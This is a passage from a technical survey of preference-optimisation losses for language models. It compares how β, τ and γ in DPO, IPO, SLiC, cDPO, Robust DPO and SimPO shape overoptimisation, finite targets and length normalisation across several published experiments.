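$$W(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

(The paper calls the second constant β, but it is unrelated to the β in the loss.) Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, beyond which moving further from the reference lowers the win rate. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a single peak but little else about the curve's shape.

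In most runs with a small β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence from the reference model kept rising. A developer who sees poor results at a small β may therefore have trained for too long. Raising β and stopping earlier both limit this divergence, but developers who evaluate only the final model from each run cannot tell which would have helped more.

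Small models did worst. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO also kept KL lower than DPO did at the same β, but the same β doesn't constrain the two methods equally. Rafailov and colleagues write IPO as $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$, which sets a target of 1/β for the gap Δ, while DPO has no such target.

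Each setting had only one run, and with 256 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring values of β may be noise. The hump is better supported, since it recurs across losses and model sizes. It also appears with DPO and SLiC on a different model, Gemma2-2b, trained on HH-RLHF.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the summarisation experiment with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, and three seeds. They used the same gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the trained models, so a mismatch between the labeller's and the judge's preferences can't explain any decline. It could have explained some of the decline in the earlier study, where people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results. At β = 0.01, most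 of the methods they tested still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse.

Results from their method hint at which side of the peak each β falls on. The method weights each pair by how probable its two responses have become relative to the reference model, with a cap on the weight. At β = 0.01, it moved the model much less than the other methods did and had a better win rate. At β = 0.1, it moved the model further than the others did and again had a better win rate. These results would make sense if ordinary DPO overshoots the best distance at 0.01 and falls short of it at 0.1, although the weighting also affects things other than the distance.

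### Where the extra probability goes

A model may get worse while learning to separate good answers from bad ones because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, which are a tiny share of everything the model could write. In their example, there are three possible responses. The data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first, and the reference model gives those two equal probability. The loss is then minimized whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. The model can do this by splitting all the probability evenly between them, or by moving nearly all of it to the third response, about which the data contain no information.

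In a toy experiment, a small recurrent network was trained to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths absent from the data, and the pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs differed a lot from one another, as one would expect if many solutions fit the loss equally well. Training on one pair is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that these losses can move probability onto unseen outputs, but not how often this happens in language models.

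The penalty implicit in the loss tracks KL less closely when β is small, as Tang and colleagues found with a squared loss. Nguyen and colleagues examined this mismatch on a problem with four actions, which the reference model chose with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and which had rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The optimal policy picks the best action about 18% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.05. For a range of β values between these, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction in which the loss's squared penalty pushes the policy with the direction that would reduce KL. The two agreed closely at large β, but at small β the agreement dropped quickly, and in places the penalty pushed the policy the wrong way.

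If overoptimisation comes from responses outside the dataset, statistics computed on the dataset should be poor indicators of it. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that for DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. For IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

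### A small β for one model and a large one for another

Meng and colleagues varied β in DPO and SimPO on their Mistral-Base setup, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had fine-tuned on open chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback. Raising β lowered KL under both losses, more steeply for DPO at the higher values. This difference is unsurprising because SimPO's loss has no reference model. But they measured KL on preferred responses from held-out data, so their results don't show drift in the model's own answers.

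On this model, smaller values of β gave better length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 despite the higher KL. Meng and colleagues suggest that a weak reference model isn't worth staying close to. Theirs was weak, with a length-controlled win rate of 8.4% before preference training. Such a model could have a long way to go before it reaches the peak of the hump.

A footnote in the same paper reports the opposite for Llama-3-Instruct, where a large value such as β = 10 worked better. The footnote doesn't name the loss, but this is almost certainly a SimPO value, because the team searched DPO only up to 0.1 and an appendix gives β = 10 and γ = 3 as the SimPO settings for a later Llama-3-Instruct run. SimPO averages log-probability over tokens, so for two 400-token responses, β = 10 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 10/400, or 0.025, which is well inside the usual DPO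 range.

The later run doesn't isolate the effect of β either, because the team also changed γ and relabelled the training pairs with a stronger reward model. SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, but DPO gained 7.9 points on the same new labels, so most of SimPO's 9-point gain could have come from the data.

### The best β depends on the pairs

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the influence of the data directly. Their first dataset was HH-RLHF, in which the two responses to a prompt are often close in quality. For the second, they kept the preferred responses but replaced every rejected one with the output of a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model, which made the difference in quality much larger. They trained Pythia models on each dataset for one epoch, using the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. GPT-4 then compared the trained models'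 responses with the preferred responses in the test data.

The table gives win rates for Pythia-1.4B in per cent, as *ξ-DPO* reproduces them.

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Very different quality | 7 | 28 | 31 |

The top row agrees with the original paper, which describes a fall from 42% to 33% and lists 42.78% for DPO at its default β of 0.1. For the bottom row, the paper describes a rise as β increases but gives the values only in a chart.

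The contrast is large, and the 7% is unlikely to be due to chance. When the two answers in a pair differ greatly in quality, one wins nearly every comparison, which is close to the case where it wins every comparison and DPO has no finite endpoint. A larger β may help with such pairs by slowing the model's changes sooner.

The experiment changes more than quality. In the second dataset, the rejected responses all come from one small Pythia model, so a model can learn to separate the pairs by identifying their source. The model in training is also a Pythia model, fine-tuned on similar data, so the rejected responses probably resemble its own. Lowering their probability might damage its ordinary output in a way that lowering the probability of poor answers from elsewhere would not. Separating these explanations would require varying the quality gap while drawing both responses from the same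 source.

The win rate is highest at the smallest β tested (0.1) for the first dataset and at the largest (0.5) for the second, so the best β could be below 0.1 for the first and above 0.5 for the second.

When Wu and colleagues mixed the two datasets, ordinary DPO had win rates of 50.2%, 50.6% and 48.0% with 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs containing responses of very different quality. At 40%, the win rate dropped to 29.2%. A β that works on one dataset can thus fail after a fairly modest change in its composition.

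### A dense sweep on three 7-billion-parameter models

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports the most finely spaced of these sweeps, with 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, on the base models Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each run trained LoRA matrices for 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step, using AdamW and a learning rate of 5 × $10^{-5}$. Pollanen does not name the preference dataset.

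Pollanen measured abilities with 14 short test items, called probes, rather than asking a judge to compare answers. Three probes covered logic, three arithmetic, four output format, two sycophancy and two negation. A probe's score is the per-token log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer.

The main claim is that Mistral's average logic score was positive only in a narrow band near β = 0.01. The table shows some of the values, and its last column gives the reported preference margin divided by β.

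| β | Logic score | Reported margin | Margin divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 | 556 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 | 375 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 | 83 |

These scores come from one seed. Pollanen repeated the run at β = 0.006 with five seeds and found a variance of 0.016 in the logic score (a standard deviation of about 0.13), while the positive scores in the band are no larger than 0.16. Five separate runs at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29 on logic, compared with +0.04 in the sweep, and −0.75 on sycophancy, compared with +1.25. Pollanen acknowledges that the edges of the band depend on the seed. The drop towards both ends of the range looks larger than the noise, so a broad hump is plausible, but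 these results don't establish the sharp "phase transition" in the paper's title.

A positive average can also come from a single probe. At β = 0.01, the three logic probes averaged about +0.05, but their individual scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the model favoured the wrong answer on two of them.

The other models behaved differently. Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative and hardly moved, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold at three values of β. Yet across the 13 runs, the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 with the preference margin. Pollanen concludes from this that developers who pick the run with the largest margin may pick a model that reasons worse.

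What that correlation means depends on whether the margin includes β, which the paper doesn't specify. The Mistral figures suggest that it does. If the margin were the plain log-ratio gap Δ, the models would have moved least at the smallest β, which is unlikely with AdamW. If the margin is βΔ, the quantity that Hugging Face's trainer logs, the figures imply that Δ shrinks from about 3,100 to 83 as β rises, as expected.

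On this reading, the margin tends to rise with β partly because β is a factor in it. If the same holds for LLaMA-2, much of the −0.91 correlation may reflect a logic score that fell only slightly as β rose, since a correlation measures how regular a fall is, regardless of its size. The corresponding correlation for Mistral was +0.27. Pollanen's advice against choosing β by the margin still stands, and the larger study by Rafailov and colleagues supports it better. But Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", while the implied gaps suggest that these models moved less at larger β.

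### Does a high β leave lasting damage?

Pollanen also tested whether the order of training matters. One set of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. With five seeds each, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second (p = 0.032). The second set also had lower format scores (−1.02 against −0.76) and lower sycophancy scores, though the difference in sycophancy was not significant. Pollanen concludes that a period at high β causes declines that persist after β is lowered.

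The second path is also twice as long, and the experiment included no comparison model trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01. Longer training alone lowered win rates in the overoptimisation experiments, so the extra steps might explain the whole difference, although lasting damage from a high β remains possible. The statistical evidence is also thin, since a rank-based test on the logic scores gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can give with five pairs.

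### How the sweeps fit together

The table sets the DPO sweeps side by side, including Kruzhilov's, which measured movement at very small β.

| Sweep | β in DPO | Model and optimiser | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | seven values | Pythia 1B to 6.9B, RMSprop | TL;DR | win rate peaks at intermediate KL |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.01 and 0.1 | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR, relabelled | early peak, then decline, at 0.01 |
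| Meng and colleagues | several values | Mistral-7B, Adam | UltraFeedback | smaller β gives higher win rate |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.5 | Pythia-1.4B, Adam | HH-RLHF, original and altered | best β depends on the pairs |
| Pollanen | 0.0005 to 0.1 | three 7B models, AdamW with LoRA | not named | logic score highest near 0.01 in Mistral |
| Kruzhilov | 0.0005 to 0.3 | Qwen3-4B, SGD with LoRA | HelpSteer3 | KL peaks near 0.0028 |

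Kruzhilov and Pollanen seem to disagree about very small values of β. At β = 0.0005, Kruzhilov's mean gap was 16, while Pollanen's margins imply a gap of about 2,800. The optimiser probably explains most of this difference, since Kruzhilov used SGD and Pollanen used AdamW. The other sweeps used RMSprop or Adam, which rescale updates much as AdamW does, so one would expect a smaller β to move the model more in those sweeps too, even down to values that nobody uses.

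The disagreement over whether a smaller β helps is harder to settle, because a hump-shaped curve is consistent with either answer. Lowering β lets the model move further, which improves it before the peak and harms it past the peak. Mistral-Base, with its weak starting point, would be before the peak at the values Meng and colleagues tried, and Llama-3.2-3B at β = 0.01 would be past it. This account is plausible, but it can fit almost any result unless experimenters report KL on the model's own answers as well as the win rate. Wu and colleagues and Pollanen give no KL figures, so their models can't be placed on the curve.

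## Why DPO has no finite target and how IPO sets one

In several of these sweeps, DPO models trained at a small β kept moving away from the reference model until the run ended. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already found a reason for this. When one response in a pair always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap Δ grows, so it has no minimum at any β. Their loss, IPO, has its minimum at a gap the developer chooses.

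### The optimum when annotators disagree

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them prefer $y_w$. The average DPO loss and its derivative are

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta) - p\big]$$

The derivative is zero when σ(βΔ) = $p$, which means that the model's predicted preference matches the annotators' actual one. Solving for the gap gives

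$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p$ = 0.9 the logarithm is about 2.2, so the best gap is 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. As $p$ approaches 1, the best gap grows without limit. At $p$ = 1 the derivative is negative everywhere, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, regardless of β or the response's probability under the reference model.

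### Data with one label per pair

Small samples of labels often look unanimous, even though unanimous preferences may be uncommon. If a dataset has one label for each pair, the recorded share is always 1. With three independent labels and a true share of 0.8, all three agree 52% of the time. A model that fits such labels exactly keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses without limit, even for pairs whose only label came from a minority.

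Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model. The regularised model underfits the labels, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The argument for an infinite gap assumes that the model can set each pair's gap independently. But a language model uses the same parameters for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can act somewhat like conflicting labels on a single pair. Any real run also ends with a finite gap, and the gap needed to reach a given loss is larger when β is smaller. Lowering the loss on a pair from 0.1 to 0.01 takes the gap from about 23 to 46 at β = 0.1, and from about 225 to 460 at β = 0.01. So β still affects how far training moves a model in a run of fixed length, as seen in the sweeps,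 even though it would not affect the result of endless training.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested that endpoint on toy problems with only a few possible responses. In one, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses, and one response beat both of the others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ rose. In another, one response never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero. They expect this second case to be common in real data, where most responses appear in very few comparisons. (The dataset printed for this second experiment contains no comparison involving that response, which is probably a misprint.) They left tests on language models to later work.

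### How IPO gets a finite target

IPO comes from a more general objective, which is to maximise the average of Ψ($p(y \succ y')$) minus τ times the KL divergence, where $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ($q$) = log($q$/(1 − $q$)) gives RLHF and DPO, because this Ψ converts a win probability into a difference in rewards.

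DPO's Ψ($q$), a function of the win probability $q$, has no upper limit. Raising $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases Ψ by 2.3, slightly more than the 2.2 increase from raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9. IPO uses Ψ($q$) = $q$ instead, so the same changes increase Ψ by 0.009 and 0.4.

The exact solution has the same form as before, with a win rate in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{p(y \succ \mu)/\tau}$$

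Here $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from μ, the source of the responses in the dataset. The optimal gap between two responses is therefore the difference between their win rates, divided by τ. Take the case where μ produces only two responses, equally often. Each meets itself half the time and wins half of those comparisons, so the win rates are ¼ + $p$/2 and ¼ + (1 − $p$)/2. They differ by $p$ − ½, and the optimal gap is

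$$\Delta = \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tau}$$

A dataset records wins rather than win rates, so IPO has to learn from individual outcomes. It counts each recorded preference in both directions. The winner's gap over the loser should be 1/τ, because the outcome was 1, and the loser's gap over the winner should be 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + \Delta^2\right] = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

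The last term is constant, and the rest is the IPO loss with its target of 1/(2τ). If a share 1 − $p$ of the labels are reversed, their target is −1/(2τ), and the weighted average of the squared errors is smallest at ($p$ − ½)/τ, as expected.

| Share preferring $y_w$ | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 139 | 3 | 30 |
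| 0.9 | 22 | 220 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 460 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 5 | 50 |

IPO also constrains the policy more tightly than DPO when τ and β are equal. Even for near-ties, where the two curves are most alike, DPO's optimal gap is about four times IPO's. Comparing DPO at β = 0.1 with IPO at τ = 0.1 therefore partly means comparing a loose setting with a strict one.

IPO's target applies to the change in the log-probability gap from the reference model, so a pair can meet the target and still be in the wrong order. In the worked example from the first section, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 5 higher than the preferred one. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5, and meeting it makes the two log-probabilities equal. At τ = 0.01, the target is 50, and meeting it makes the preferred response's log-probability 45 higher.

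### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

IPO's target is in log-probability units, so its effect depends on whether the code sums or averages each response's token log-probabilities. For two 200-token responses, summing makes the gap between them 200 times as large as averaging does.

| τ | Target 1/(2τ) | Total gap if the code sums | Total gap if the code averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 |
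| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |

When log-probabilities are summed over tokens, τ = 0.1 requires only a small change per token. If only the rejected response changes, the log-probability of its tokens has to fall by an average of 0.025, which makes each token about 2.5% less probable. When log-probabilities are averaged instead, the average fall has to be 5, which makes each token about 148 times less probable. At τ = 0.01 the averaged target is 50 per token, which a model is unlikely to reach, so the loss keeps widening the margin for the whole run, much as DPO does.

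Hugging Face's trainer had early problems with its IPO loss. The release *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer* added IPO support. The notes for a later release, version 0.7.11 (*DPO important fixes*), report that a fix to the IPO loss led to consistent results in new experiments. Argilla's blog post *RLHF and alternatives* told readers to use the trainer's development version for IPO because of a "discrepancy". The release notes don't explain the fault or give scores at different values of β, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

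The fix probably concerned averaging. An older Hugging Face manual describes the IPO loss as averaged over the completion's log-likelihoods, "unlike DPO which is summed only". It attributes this to the IPO paper, but the published loss uses the probability of the whole response without dividing by length. Averaging also changes the total gap that each β in a sweep sets. For 200-token responses, β = 0.1 with averages sets the same total gap as β = 0.0005 with sums.

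The current Hugging Face manual doesn't mention averaging and explains only that β stands for τ in IPO. β defaults to 0.1 for every loss, so anyone who switches from DPO to IPO without changing it gets a target of 5. They then have to check the code to find out whether that target is per response or per token.

### Label smoothing and hinge losses

A developer can also give DPO a finite target by assuming that some labels are wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) does this with a constant ε, the assumed share of flipped labels. In the form that Kruzhilov gives,

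$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This technique, called label smoothing, applies the average loss for disagreeing annotators, with $p$ = 1 − ε, to a pair that has only one label. With ε = 0.1, the optimum is again 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. Reducing ε to 0.01 roughly doubles both. ε must be below one half, because at one half the labels would carry no information.

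Robust DPO uses the same constant for a different purpose, and it does not stop the push. It corrects the loss so that, if a share ε of labels really are flipped, the average equals the loss on clean labels. The correction that achieves this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Because the sign of the second term has changed, this loss has no lower bound for a pair with one label. It keeps falling as the gap Δ widens, and it pushes Δ up harder than plain DPO does. In the current Hugging Face trainer, `label_smoothing` sets ε for Robust DPO, typically to 0.1. Raising it there to limit Δ will strengthen the push to widen Δ instead.

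The hinge loss from SLiC, max(0, 1 − βΔ), has a constant gradient in Δ until Δ reaches 1/β, and zero gradient beyond that. This cutoff is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. Unlike with DPO and IPO, the best gap doesn't depend on how strong the preference is. It is 1/β whether 51% of annotators or all of them prefer one response.

The 1 in the formula is essential. Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* omits this constant from the hinge and uses the reference model's own preference as the margin for each pair. A model that starts as a copy of the reference then has zero loss on every pair and hardly learns. Cho expects the original DPO loss to be close to zero at that point too, but it starts at log 2 with a gradient of β/2.

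The losses also treat a pair differently once it has passed the target. The table uses the value 0.1 for β, τ and ε.

| Loss | Gap where the push stops | Gradient at Δ = 0 | Gradient at Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | never | −0.05 | −0.0007 |
| cDPO | 22 | −0.04 | +0.009 |
| SLiC hinge | 10 | −0.1 | 0 |
| IPO | 5 | −10 | +90 |

A negative gradient widens the gap and a positive one narrows it. Gradient sizes are comparable only within a row. When a pair overshoots the target, cDPO narrows the gap with a gradient that, for this ε, is at most a quarter of its initial size. IPO's gradient grows in proportion to the overshoot, and at Δ = 50 it is nine times its initial size.

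### How well the finite target works

Meng and colleagues found that IPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings, which covered base and instruction-tuned versions of a Mistral and a Llama 3 model. They tuned both methods, so an untuned τ doesn't obviously explain the gap, but they tried only four values of τ, which is a coarse search. The result is evidence against IPO as a better default. It doesn't refute the argument about unanimous preferences, because a win rate measures answer quality, whereas IPO was derived to limit overfitting.

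The squared loss may be part of the problem. After training, the pair in the worked example had Δ = 10. At τ = 0.1 its IPO loss is (10 − 5)² = 25, the same as before training, even though the model has learned the preference. A pair at Δ = 105 has a loss of 10,000, as much as 400 pairs at their starting loss. Log-probabilities summed over long responses can easily differ by that much, so a few such pairs could dominate the training signal and push the model to reduce their Δ.

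*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can therefore fall together.

Under IPO, as under DPO, probability can also move to responses outside the dataset. In an appendix example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, three responses again start out equally probable, and the dataset contains only comparisons between the first two. If the first always wins and τ = 0.1, IPO's target for the ratio of their probabilities is about 148. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.006 and 0.094 meet that target, and so do 0.0148, 0.0001 and 0.985. The paper's proof that IPO has a single optimum assumes that the dataset's source can produce every response the reference model can, and that the loss averages over all of them. No real dataset satisfies these assumptions,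 which may be why IPO's win rates still rose and then fell in most of the overoptimisation experiments.

### When preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry

DPO's optimum can also be wrong when it is finite, because no set of rewards can produce some preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built a test with four responses, the first three of which form such a cycle. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and the fourth. They report that at a setting of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, while DPO favoured the first because of its 99% win rate over the second.

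That result depends on which comparisons the data contain. At DPO's optimum, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the observed one. If every pair appears equally often, the four responses have average win rates of 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, counting each response's comparison with itself as 0.5. DPO and IPO then both rank the fourth response first, but IPO at τ = 0.1 gives it about 78% of the probability, while DPO at β = 0.1 gives it more than 99.9%.

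The order changes if some pairs are compared much more often than others. Suppose the first and second responses are compared a hundred times as often as any other pair. DPO then has to reproduce their 99% win rate almost exactly, which takes a reward difference of about 4, and the first response ends up above the fourth. IPO converts the same 99% into a difference of only 0.49/τ and still ranks the fourth response first, though narrowly. Changing β would not fix DPO's ranking, because it rescales all the gaps by the same factor.

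## SimPO: length normalisation and the target margin

IPO's target is a distance from the reference model. SimPO has no reference model, so the target in its loss, −log σ(β$d$ − γ), applies to $d$, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' average per-token log-probabilities under the trained model. The value of γ is hard to interpret without knowing β, because it corresponds to a gap of γ/β, which shrinks as β grows.

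### Training without a reference model

One reason to drop the reference model is to save time and memory, because DPO runs every response through this frozen model as well as the model in training. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. They acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately.

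The other reason is that DPO rewards a change in probability relative to the reference model, while the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. As with IPO, a pair can therefore count as correctly ranked even though the rejected response is still more probable. Meng and colleagues found that among the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

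It's less clear how much the mismatch harms the answers. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the best, ranks whole answers by average log-probability. But Meng and colleagues generated their AlpacaEval 2 answers by sampling one token at a time, without ranking whole answers.

SimPO also lacked a derivation like DPO's until Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supplied most of one. They replaced the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses. With α as the weight on the bonus, the optimal policy and the reward it implies are

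$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}, \qquad r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha\log Z(x)$$

As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards. The result is DPO with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. Neither length normalisation nor γ follows from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as empirical additions. Normalising for length by replacing α with β/|$y$| also divides log $Z(x)$ by each response's length, so the two log $Z(x)$ terms cancel only if the lengths are equal.

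An entropy bonus restrains a model less reliably than a KL penalty. The KL penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference, which pulls it back, but the entropy bonus grows as the model's responses become less probable. Çağatan and Akgün compared the two in reinforcement learning on the TL;DR summaries. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Pythia models with the KL penalty trained stably, while those with the entropy bonus overoptimised regardless of the bonus's weight. These models learned from new answers they generated themselves, so the result may not carry over to SimPO, which uses fixed pairs. Meng and colleagues measured a fairly low KL after SimPO training, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models.

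### Why SimPO averages over tokens

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so a longer response usually has a lower sum. Suppose two responses average −1 per token, and the preferred one has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100. Their sums are −200 and −100, so the model would have to close a gap of 100 to make them equal. If the preferred response is the shorter one, it starts 100 ahead, so the loss is almost zero and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. With a loss on the raw sums, the model would therefore learn mainly from pairs in which the longer response is preferred.

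DPO mostly avoids this problem because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which contains a similar length effect. SimPO has no reference model, so it divides the log-probability by the response's length instead. Both responses in the example then score −1, and $d$ is zero.

Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and response length on held-out data, and found 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation. A high value means the model tends to give longer responses a higher probability per token. The correlation doesn't directly predict how long the model's own answers will be, and DPO's answers were usually shorter than SimPO's despite DPO's higher correlation.

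### Converting β between SimPO and DPO

How SimPO's β compares with DPO's depends on response length. With β = 2 and a 200-token answer, each nat (one unit of natural log-probability) in the sum has a weight of 2/200, or 0.01, which is the lowest β that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO. The table gives the equivalent weight for other lengths.

| SimPO β | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
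| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

No single DPO β is therefore equivalent to a given SimPO β across a whole dataset. SimPO divides β by response length, so the weight on each nat of log-probability can differ even within a pair. At β = 2, this weight is 0.02 for a 100-token preferred response and 0.005 for a 400-token rejected one. DPO gives each nat the same weight in both responses, so longer responses tend to get larger updates because they have more tokens to adjust.

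The conversion accounts only for scale. Every DPO pair starts training with a reward gap of zero, while a SimPO pair's starting gap depends on the initial model.

### γ as a soft threshold

The gradient of the SimPO loss with respect to the per-token gap $d$ has size βσ(γ − β$d$), which is half its maximum when $d$ = γ/β. The table gives this threshold for the four settings that Meng and colleagues published and for their later Llama-3-Instruct run.

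| Model | β | γ | Threshold γ/β | Probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, later run | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.35 |

A threshold of 0.8 means that the geometric mean of the preferred response's token probabilities is 2.23 times that of the rejected response's. If the rejected response averages a probability of 0.3 per token, the preferred one has to average about 0.67. For two 200-token responses, the total log-probabilities differ by 160, which makes the preferred response about $10^{69}$ times as probable.

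The threshold is soft because the gradient changes gradually around it. In the Mistral-Base setting, the gradient's size is 83% of the maximum at $d$ = 0, 50% at 0.8 and 17% at 1.6. Although the threshold's position depends on γ/β, only β affects its sharpness. The gradient falls from 90% to 10% of its maximum as $d$ increases by 4.4/β, which is 2.2 at β = 2 and 0.44 at β = 10.

SimPO still pushes a pair apart at half its maximum strength when the gap in average log-probability reaches γ/β, although *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the push as ending there. Unlike IPO's loss, SimPO's never pushes a labelled pair's gap back down. As with DPO, the optimal reward gap is finite only when annotators disagree, and raising γ increases it. If 80% of annotators prefer $y_w$, the optimal reward gap is 1.39 at γ = 0 and 2.72 at γ = 1.6.

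DPO already contains a comparable margin. Separating the reference model's terms from the trained model's turns its loss into

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \gamma_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\,\big(\ell_w^{\text{ref}} - \ell_l^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the trained model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and the superscript marks the reference model's. The margin $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ differs for each pair. In the worked example it is 0.1 × (−5), or −0.5, because the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability. Çağatan and Akgün regard SimPO's γ as a fixed substitute for this margin. They point out that the batch averages of the reference model's log-probability difference stayed in a narrow range while they trained a Pythia model with DPO.

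Data in *ξ-DPO* suggest that γ does more than imitate a typical reference margin. Fan and colleagues measured the starting model's per-token gap between preferred and rejected responses, scaled by the two responses' combined average log-probability. The median was zero on all four preference datasets they tested, so the starting model favoured the rejected response about as often as the preferred one. A constant chosen to imitate a typical reference margin would therefore be near zero. Meng and colleagues used γ values of 0.3 and 1.4 on two of those datasets, which adds pressure that a reference model would not supply on average.

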